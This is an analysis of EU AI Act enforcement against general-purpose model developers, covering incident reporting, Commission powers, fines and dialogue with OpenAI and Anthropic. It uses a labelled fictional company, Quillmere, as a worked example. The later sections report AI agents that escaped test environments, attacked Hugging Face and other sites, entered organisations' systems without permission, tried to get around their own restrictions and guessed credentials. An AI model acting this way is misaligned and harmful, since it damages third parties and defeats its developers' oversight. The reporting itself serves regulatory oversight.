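There are decent arguments that developers must also report incidents that happen before release. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's *development*, and the Commission treats the lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run. Article 52 can require notification before training has finished, so legislators can't have meant to exclude everything that happens before release. But if legislators had to write an explicit rule to cover models in training, the lack of one for incidents suggests that Article 2(8) still excludes incidents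 before release.

How much this matters depends on the model:

- **A new version of a released model.** Because the Commission treats both versions as one model, that model is already on the market, and the exclusion for earlier testing should no longer help the company.
- **An unreleased model that the company already uses internally.** Internal use can itself count as placing on the market, so a company that relies on the model to run its public service may owe a report before any customer has access.
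- **An entirely new model used only in research.** Here the exclusion is strongest, and a legal duty to report is doubtful.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The exception probably doesn't cover a research model that gets online by accident, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. Article 2(8) also makes no distinction based on consequences, so if a research model damaged another company's servers during a test, its developer could argue that the reporting duty doesn't apply, even though the duty exists for this kind of harm.

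The Code is clearer than the law. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which, according to a recital, includes development before release. So a signatory whose model exfiltrates its own weights during development has committed to reporting it within five days, whether or not the law requires this.

### A reporting calendar

Quillmere is a fictional developer in Toronto that has signed all three chapters of the Code. On 11 January 2027, it finalises the plan for its first systemic-risk model and estimates the training compute at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Training starts a week later, and the model goes on sale in the EU on 1 June. On 16 September, the security team discovers that an intruder has copied the weights.

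| Date | Report | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 18 January 2027 | Informal contact with the AI Office during training, on no fixed schedule | Expectation |
| 22 January | Notification (latest possible date: 25 January) | Law |
| 26 February | AI Office gets access to the Framework, which Quillmere approved on 19 February | Code |
| 1 June | Interim Model Report, on the day of release | Code |
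| 22 June | Full Model Report | Code |
| 21 September | Initial report on the theft | Law, as the Commission reads it; deadline from the Code |
| 19 October | Intermediate report | Law for the duty to report, Code for the date |
| 29 October | Updated Model Report, which Quillmere approved on 22 October | Code |
| 4 January 2028 | Final report on the theft | Law for the duty to report, Code for the date |

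Quillmere's location makes almost no difference, except that it needs an EU representative in place before 1 June, who can submit the documents. Paragraph 103 contains no exception for breaches outside the EU, so it would still apply if the intruder broke into a server in Canada.

The deadline for approving the Framework depends on the date of the notification. If Quillmere had waited until 25 January to notify, its deadline would have been three days later. In June, it takes the full 15 business days for the Model Report, which is allowed only because the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

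The five days for reporting the theft include a weekend. The Code sets incident deadlines in "days" and deadlines for the Framework and Model Report in "business days", presumably on purpose. Quillmere sends its next report four weeks after the initial one. It resolves the incident on 5 November, before another intermediate report is due, and then has 60 days to submit the final report.

The updated Model Report has no fixed deadline until Quillmere approves it. The Code says only that companies should complete updates within a reasonable time. An update seems unavoidable because Quillmere's safety case presumably relied on controlling who could use the model, and whoever has the weights can remove its safeguards. The update restarts the six-month period, so the next update is due by 29 April 2028 if the model is still among Quillmere's most capable.

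### Without a signature

If Quillmere had not signed the Code, the notification and the incident reports would be the only reports it clearly owed by law. The notification would be the same. Quillmere would have to report the theft "without undue delay", but with no fixed number of days and no schedule for follow-up reports. The Commission would probably still judge the timing against the Code's five days, because it has no other benchmark. Reporting after eight days would be easier to defend than reporting after six weeks.

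Quillmere would not owe the AI Office a Framework or a Model Report. The AI Office would instead expect Quillmere to explain its own measures, as the guidelines describe. This explanation could be much shorter than a Model Report, but Quillmere couldn't know in advance whether it would satisfy the AI Office.

Quillmere could also still argue in court that the theft of model weights is not a serious incident under the Act. Outside the Code, that classification rests on paragraph 103 alone. Signatories have largely given up this argument in practice, because they have committed to reporting stolen weights and gain little by disputing the classification.

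## What can the Commission compel, and by what steps?

When a developer ignores the AI Office's expectations or sends explanations that don't satisfy it, Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act allow the Commission to demand information, test the model, and require the developer to change it or withdraw it from the market. Article 101 allows the Commission to impose fines. The powers in Articles 91 to 93 are broadly designed to escalate in sequence, as Lawfare describes, but the Commission can skip steps, and the Act does not require it to try informal dialogue first.

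### Requests for information

*Article 91* (European Commission edition) allows the Commission to request the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach to make a request. It may also request information when the Scientific Panel asks it to and shows that the panel needs the information for its work.

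The request has to state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum deadline. Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission must consider all the interests concerned when it sets a deadline, and may extend it if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons. Lawyers can answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any mistakes.

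The provider "shall supply the information requested". Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to do so or gives a wrong or incomplete answer. However, Article 91 requires the request to warn only about fines for wrong or incomplete answers, so a company might wrongly conclude that silence is safer than a hasty reply.

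The Commission's power to request information under Article 91 covers most of what the AI Office hopes to receive voluntarily. The Commission can demand the evaluation results and risk assessments that a Model Report would contain, even from a company that has not signed the Code. Informal cooperation gives the AI Office this information earlier, and the Office doesn't have to know what to ask for. It may also cover models that Article 91 doesn't, because the article applies only to providers, and a company still training its first model may not be one yet.

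### Whether a "simple" request is voluntary

According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its first formal requests, issued in August 2026, "Simple request for information". The AI Act uses the term "simple request" elsewhere, in Article 75a, which the Omnibus added. Under that article, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, the AI Office can ask for information either by simple request or by decision. When it makes a simple request, it must tell the company that the company does not have to answer, but that any answer must be correct and not misleading.

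Article 75a concerns AI systems, though, while Article 91 concerns models. Article 91 has no category of simple requests, so a provider has to answer any request made under it, whatever the request is called. Mondaq draws the same distinction.

A request's title could still matter when the Commission considers a fine, because the Commission has to show intent or negligence. If the Commission also wrote in the request that answering was optional, the company would have a good defence for not answering. The title alone would be a weak defence, because the request must also include its legal basis, and the company's lawyers could look up Article 91.

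The two sets of rules are easy to confuse because the AI Office can supervise the same company under both. *Article 75*, in the European Commission's edition, makes the Office responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot built on the company's own model. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Its powers over these systems are in some ways stronger than its powers over models. The table compares the two sets of powers, using ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments* for the penalties on systems.

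| | Models | AI systems under the AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to answer a request for information | Always | Only if the AI Office makes the request by decision |
| Highest fine for a wrong answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Inspection of business premises | Not among the powers in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes |
| Daily penalty for continued refusal | Article 101 creates no such power | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
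| Fine for breaking a binding commitment | Not listed | Listed |

If a provider withholds documents about a model, officials can't use Article 91 to enter its offices and copy them, but they might find them while inspecting the company's chatbot. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which includes the rules on models. It is less certain whether the Office could deliberately use a chatbot inspection to investigate the model, because it has to tell the company the purpose of the inspection.

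The lack of a daily penalty for model providers looks like a drafting accident. Article 101 sets out how to determine the amount of a "fine or periodic penalty payment", but only gives the Commission the power to impose fines. A provider that refuses to answer for months therefore risks a larger fine, since duration affects the amount, but not a penalty that accrues daily.

### Model evaluations

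Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It can do so in two situations:

- It needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a systemic-risk model, in particular after the Scientific Panel has raised a formal alert.

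In the second situation, the AI Office doesn't have to send a request for information first. It doesn't have to wait for an alert either, because the Act gives an alert only as the main example.

A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing access. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must also specify the technical means and conditions of access. It may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, presumably because slow responses would make it impractical to run several thousand test questions.

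The Act mentions access through an API (the interface through which other companies' software uses a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also request access to the model's weights, to the infrastructure that hosts it, and to its internal state while it is running, which evaluators may inspect and modify. It can request any level of access that the provider's own employees have. An evaluator with only API access sees the model's answers, while one with the weights can also test how easily further training removes its safeguards.

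CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) presents the technology industry's objections to the draft regulation. The trade association called the proposed access unlimited and disproportionate, and wanted the Commission to use APIs where possible and treat deeper access as a last resort because of the risk to trade secrets. The final text requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, but doesn't require the Commission to try an API first. The Act explicitly mentions source code, so legislators clearly had more than API access in mind, but it is harder to tell whether they also meant everything an employee can see.

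The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that record the evaluation, as far as necessary to keep it reliable and confidential. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train the model to pass. CCIA Europe objected that logs are an important part of security, which Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to maintain. The concern is reasonable, because an intruder with deep access to a model would also want the logs off. The association proposed running the tests in a controlled environment with the logs on, but the Commission kept the power to have them switched off.

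The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose them through a public call or directly from the Scientific Panel, and must check their ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months. CCIA Europe complained that providers had no formal way to object to an expert. The final text lets providers submit reasoned observations, but these are grounds for removing an expert only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

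### Measures, up to withdrawal

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Article 53, which contains the duties of all providers, and Article 54, which covers the EU representative;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
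- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

"Request" is a polite word for these measures, since the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

The Commission's power under Article 93 to order compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. If a company releases such a model after a superficial risk assessment, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55 but cannot use this power to order a better assessment. To require safeguards, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern. An informal conversation could persuade the company to improve its assessment, which the Commission has no direct way to order.

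Article 93 sets no separate condition for restricting or withdrawing a model. Read literally, it allows the Commission to take a model off the market without evaluating it first, as long as this is necessary and appropriate. In practice, the Commission would find this hard to show without detailed evidence about the model.

Article 93 also doesn't specify what a request for measures must contain. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that some requirements come from Article 94 of the AI Act, which gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, an older EU law on product safety. The authority must state the exact grounds for its measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond beforehand. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

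### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before requesting information, access or measures, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, which the Act provides as a step between informal talk and compulsion. A provider can't insist on a dialogue. It can presumably decline one, because Article 101 contains no fine for refusing, though the Commission could then go straight to a formal request.

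The Act gives little detail on how these dialogues should work. Only Article 92 describes their topics, which are the provider's internal testing, safeguards against systemic risks and other procedures for reducing those risks. A technical compliance dialogue could easily cover the same topics with the same people. The main practical difference is that a structured dialogue can end in legally binding commitments.

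The Commission can make commitments from the provider of a systemic-risk model binding only if the provider offers them in a dialogue that the AI Office opens before requesting measures under Article 93. The commitments must be to implement safeguards against a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission's decision to make them binding also declares that there are no further grounds for action. For example, if the AI Office were worried that Quillmere's model could help someone make a biological weapon, Quillmere could offer to restrict certain answers to vetted researchers. Lawfare compares the procedure to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering to change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law.

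A promise that Quillmere makes informally, or in a structured dialogue before a request for information or an evaluation, does not become binding in this way. If both sides want it to bind, the AI Office first has to open a structured dialogue under Article 93, and Quillmere has to repeat its offer there. Commitments on copyright or documentation don't qualify, because they don't address a systemic risk.

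It is unclear how the Commission can penalise a provider that breaks a binding commitment. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings that it has closed. It could then fine the provider for the original breach of the Act, if there was one. It could also argue that breaking a commitment amounts to failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, for which Article 101 provides a fine. This argument seems weak, because the provider offered the commitment and the Commission did not request it. In 2026, legislators also added an explicit fine for broken commitments to the rules on AI systems but not to Article 101, which makes it harder to argue that Article 101 already covers them.

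### Interim measures

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. The regulation sets no limit on how long the measures can last.

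Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* described the same power in the draft. CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete it. The association argued that the power went beyond the Act because existing law allows such measures only against AI systems. It added that blocking a model could affect many products built on it and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. It also objected that providers would have no right to be heard, and asked the Commission, if it kept the power, to add that right and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the power without making either change.

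CCIA Europe's opposition is unsurprising because it represents computer, communications and internet companies, but its main argument is strong. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. The Act lets the regulation fill in details only for evaluations and fine proceedings. An order to keep a model off the market before any proceedings begin is hard to describe as a detail of either.

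The Commission's best reply is probably that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model, and that interim measures are just a quicker way to do so. But Article 93 does not mention a prima facie finding, and nothing in it empowers the Commission to add one through an implementing regulation. The objection about the right to be heard is weaker, because Article 94 already gives providers this right, except in urgent cases.

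A provider that receives such an order could challenge it in the EU courts, which would have to decide whether the power is lawful. Ignoring the order would be riskier, although Article 101 does not list interim measures. To fine a provider for disobeying, the Commission would have to treat the order as a measure under Article 93.

### Proceedings that may end in a fine

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began to apply. Under the regulation, the Commission opens proceedings when it is considering a fine, but it can use Articles 91 to 93 without opening proceedings. A complaint can also lead to proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model can complain if it believes the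 model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can then request access to the Commission's file, subject to confidentiality rules, and has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission can extend the deadline but doesn't have to consider anything that arrives late. The draft set a minimum of 14 days for the reply, while CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks, and up to two months for complex cases.

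The answer may be no longer than 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. Each page can hold up to 4,700 characters, so the limit is more generous than it sounds. CCIA Europe wanted exceptions for complex technical cases, but the final text has none.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by a decision. If the case began with a complaint, it has to hear the complainant first. It can later reopen the case, for instance if:

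- the provider breaks its binding commitments;
- the decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks from the model change significantly.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to reopen cases only when it finds significant new evidence. The final text is broader, so a provider can't be sure that a closed case will stay closed if the model or its uses change.

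The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Requests for information or access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings restart the five years. If a company's breach ends in March 2028, the Commission normally has until March 2033 to fine it. If it invites the company to a structured dialogue in February 2031, it has until February 2036. Further steps could extend the deadline to March 2038 at the latest, plus any time during which a Commission decision is before the Court of Justice.

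These are only examples, because any action that the Commission takes "for the purpose of its investigation or proceedings" restarts the five years. A question in a technical compliance dialogue could do so if the AI Office asks it as part of an investigation. Without a closed list, which CCIA Europe had asked for, a provider may not know whether an apparently informal email has restarted the period.

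### How large a fine can be

Article 101 has one ceiling, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to providers that intentionally or negligently:

- breach the rules on models;
- fail to answer a request for information, or answer it wrongly;
- fail to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- refuse access for an evaluation.

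Lawfare mistakenly gives a lower ceiling, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. Article 101 contains no such figures. They probably come from Article 99(5), which, according to Mondaq, covers wrong information that providers of AI systems give to national authorities or to the bodies that certify their systems. The difference matters most to the largest companies, as these hypothetical examples show.

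| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Actual ceiling | Ceiling for refusing information, according to Lawfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | €3 billion |

For companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the fixed amount is the maximum fine. In theory, the smallest company in the table could be fined three quarters of its annual turnover for refusing a request for information, while the largest could be fined 3 percent. Article 99 caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, but Article 101 has no such rule.

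The Commission must keep the fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a small company is unlikely to face the full €15 million for a late answer. It must also take into account commitments under the Code of Practice and binding commitments under Article 93. A provider can ask the Court of Justice to review a fine, but the Court can increase it as well as reduce or cancel it.

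## How has informal cooperation worked since August 2025?

For a year after providers' duties began, the Commission could use almost none of the powers described above. The AI Office depended on the few reports that the Act requires and on whatever else providers chose to tell it. Since August 2026 it has been able to use formal powers as well as informal cooperation, and it has sent formal requests to companies it was already talking to.

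Public information about these contacts comes mainly from Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesperson, from interviews with Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, and from journalists citing unnamed sources. The accounts conflict in places, even on whether a developer reported an incident.

### A year without enforcement powers

According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, the Commission planned to cover the gap with alerts from the Scientific Panel, which it believed the AI Office could act on from August 2025. But the panel was not appointed until 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). For ten of the twelve months, no panel existed to raise alerts, so the AI Office had to learn about new risks largely from the developers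 themselves.

In March 2026, an official said the AI Office wanted companies to prepare more actively for the rules, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official said some smaller providers had been open but larger ones had hesitated to share information, citing the summary of training content as an example.

That example is more informative than the general complaint because Article 53 requires providers to publish the summary. A large company that withheld it was either relying on the later deadline for models released before August 2025 or failing to comply. Until August 2026, the AI Office could do little about non-compliance except ask again.

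The remark fits poorly with the European Commission's FAQ, which describes a year of information and dialogue with the developers of the most advanced models. Both accounts could be true, since a company may discuss its safety tests at length and still prefer not to describe its training data because doing so could expose it to copyright claims. The remark is also only one official's impression, and the FAQ contains no figures to check it against.

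### GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos

Talks about two models in spring 2026 give a better idea of what the Commission could get by asking. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities, but had not released it to the public. EU institutions wanted to examine it because a model that finds software weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders.

On 6 May, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli told a European Parliament committee that the Office had held some discussions with Anthropic but had not obtained access to Mythos. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that she also said the Office's analysis of Mythos had found significant capabilities, so the Office had evidently relied on other information. Sioli hoped that Anthropic, as a signatory of the Code, would keep its commitments if it released the model more widely.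 That week, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for the company. LaCasse reports that Osborne presented it as a way to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure, and said that OpenAI was contacting member states too. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the purpose as letting regulators monitor the model's deployment and address security concerns, which is closer to supervision. The offer also helped OpenAI commercially, because it made the company look like the helpful alternative while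 the EU was pressing its competitor.

In *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*, Landauro reports that Regnier told a press briefing on 11 May that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access. Regnier said the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and had "good exchanges", but had not yet discussed access. He also said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed once the enforcement powers started in August.

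In May the Commission could not demand access under Article 92, and it's doubtful whether Anthropic had placed Mythos on the EU market. Anthropic was turning down a request that it had no legal duty to accept. The Commission could probably apply no more pressure than praising Anthropic's competitor in public and reminding Anthropic about August.

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Commission officials planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about Mythos and ask for EU access (Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The timing suggests that the visit helped, if it went ahead as planned, but the public pressure and the approach of August may have mattered just as much. Virkkunen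 repeated the point about August in a written answer to a member of Parliament, saying that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary".

After the US government issued export control orders, it took the EU months to test Mythos, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* ENISA's wait had little to do with Anthropic's willingness to cooperate. By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the timeline in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). An unnamed EU official admitted in October that the access problem could come up again.

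So by September, OpenAI's readiness and Anthropic's reluctance had led to much the same result, apparently with newer models than those at issue in May. It is less clear whether Commission staff ever tried GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to LaCasse's headline, OpenAI granted access, but the article itself and the other two reports describe an offer.

The access also went to ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so its findings can reach the Office, but its tests are not an evaluation under Article 92. A formal demand under that article might not have shortened the wait, because it would have bound Anthropic but not the US government, and a company can't easily hand over something its own government forbids it to export.

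### Incidents and who reported them

While ENISA was waiting, developers disclosed that during tests they had lost control of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision). In mid-July, an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of July, Anthropic revealed that three models it was testing had entered the computer systems of three organisations without permission, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports.

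In these two cases, informal cooperation worked roughly as the Commission would want. On 31 July, officials said that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public and would provide more information. The officials left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed a report on the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act.

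Outside researchers investigated two earlier incidents that became public in September. From 11 May to 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for developers, to leave results, links and hints for other agents. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September.

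Six days later, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the attempts and that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

| Incident | Who made it public | Did the developer tell the AI Office? |
| --- | --- | --- |
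| OpenAI agents on RubyGems, May 2026 | Outside researchers | No formal report as of 18 September |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki, May to July 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI agent at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Yes, informally and in a formal report |
| Anthropic models at three organisations, disclosed in July 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, before the incidents became public |

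The conflicting accounts of whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki incident stem from a briefing on 7 September, at which Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Reuters story, treated this as a report on DseWiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported DseWiki. Regnier's words fit either account. In the longer version of his remarks carried by EFE, he first says that the Commission is aware of the incident and then that it has received "an incident report", without saying which incident the report covers. He may have meant a report on the Hugging Face incident. He declined to say when the report had arrived.

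A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report about the RubyGems incident. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the AI Act required one, but Euractiv points out that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. If OpenAI's account is right, its agents caused none of the harms that the Act lists, so the duty to report probably didn't apply. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident appears to have been the most serious of its known incidents.

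The Code doesn't fully close the gap. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, its reporting deadlines do not cover an event like the one on DseWiki. Proactive reporting could be most useful to the AI Office in such cases, because a company can keep quiet about them without clearly breaking the law or its commitments. OpenAI published its promised framework in mid-September to report incidents faster, and disclosed further cases of unexpected model behaviour at the same time.

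Developers may also fail to report incidents because they haven't noticed them. In November, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that these and other companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). According to Soares, Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. Better relations with the AI Office would not help a developer report incidents it misses. That requires better monitoring, which was one of the subjects of the first formal requests.

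### The first formal requests

The AI Office most likely sent these requests on 24 August 2026, the date given by Mätzler, whose firm may well have handled one. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported by 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen posted about the Commission's enforcement on LinkedIn on the weekend of Saturday 29 August, so Mondaq may have mistaken the date of her post for that of the requests.

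Mondaq's figure of more than 30 companies for the copyright requests also looks wrong. When the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, it gave "more than 30" as the total for both kinds of request. In October, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on security and about 20 on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to roughly the Commission's total.

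In its security questions, the Commission asked how developers guard their models against theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. These details come from Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv. Virkkunen later said the Commission had enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. So even the formal requests included some of the advice the AI Office gives in its dialogues.

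#### Whether close dialogue spared anyone

In early September, it looked as if a good relationship with the AI Office could spare a provider a formal request. According to Nemko Digital, Virkkunen said in the interview that the Commission had not sent requests to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months. Cornelißen cites a similar Agence Europe report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. OpenAI and Anthropic seemed the obvious candidates to avoid one, since Regnier had just said the Commission was in close contact with both.

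That turned out to be wrong, or at least not true for long. On 9 October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, along with several Chinese companies (dpa's *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). A month later, she said the August request on security had gone to all the main AI companies and all had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

If her later statement is accurate, all the leading developers received the security questions, including those in close dialogue with the Commission. But "all the main companies" is a loose phrase, and with about ten recipients, one or two developers may have been left out. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have received their requests after the first batch, but even then their close contact with the Commission would have delayed the requests by only a few weeks.

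Dialogue more likely made a difference for the copyright requests. But the companies that had stayed out of the dialogues had also failed to publish their training summaries, so nobody outside the Commission can tell whether joining the dialogues would have been enough.

### From September to December

The Commission kept talking to developers after it sent the requests, Regnier said at the time, according to the news report *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. His tone changed at a briefing on 11 September, when he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. At the same briefing, the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI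 and Anthropic.

A week later, a spokesperson told Euractiv that the Commission was talking with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to "alignment and control" techniques, which are methods for making models do what their developers intend and for containing them when they don't. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also proposed talks with the leading developers on how to "pace" the technology, which would add political discussions to the technical ones. According to the Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

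The most direct account of why the AI Office moved from talking to formal requests appeared a few days later. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent its requests. Constantin takes this from the broadcaster Euronews and had not verified it independently. If the account is accurate, it would be a clear example of dialogue that was "not sufficient", in the words of the AI Office's FAQ, even though the companies had cooperated.

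Virkkunen gave a similar reason on the record in November. On 6 November, the AI Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone because, she said, their incident reports did not give it a full picture. According to Diário de Notícias, the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices since.

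Some of the answers could affect whether the Commission has a case, because the exclusion for research and testing may depend on which model was involved. The location may matter too. In October, Regnier said that the Commission could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Article 2(8) contains no such condition, so the Commission would have to defend this reading in court.

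On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. These people suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument would not depend on whether each event was a serious incident, but the Commission would still have to overcome the research exclusion. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. That was still its position on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

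Bloomberg's sources date the requests about the breaches to October, while Virkkunen dates her questions to 6 November. The two are so similar that they may be the same requests with one date wrong, although the Euronews report suggests that there was an earlier round. Virkkunen's date is more reliable because she was speaking openly about events three days earlier.

### When dialogue gives way to compulsion

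The AI Office seems to make formal requests when it lacks information, whatever the reason. Within about three weeks of gaining the power to make them, it sent requests to companies that had stayed out of its dialogues. If Euronews is right, it also sent them to companies it was in close contact with, because their documents left too many questions unanswered. A formal request is therefore weak evidence that relations have broken down. The talks with OpenAI and Anthropic continued afterwards.

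Cooperation could reduce a fine, but it offers little protection against fine proceedings themselves, because they would concern what the companies did. In May, the Commission presented OpenAI as more open than Anthropic, but by December it was reportedly preparing the same step against both. OpenAI's record on reporting incidents may have undone any goodwill its offer had earned, but Anthropic was no better off, even though it had told the Commission about its incidents before they became public.

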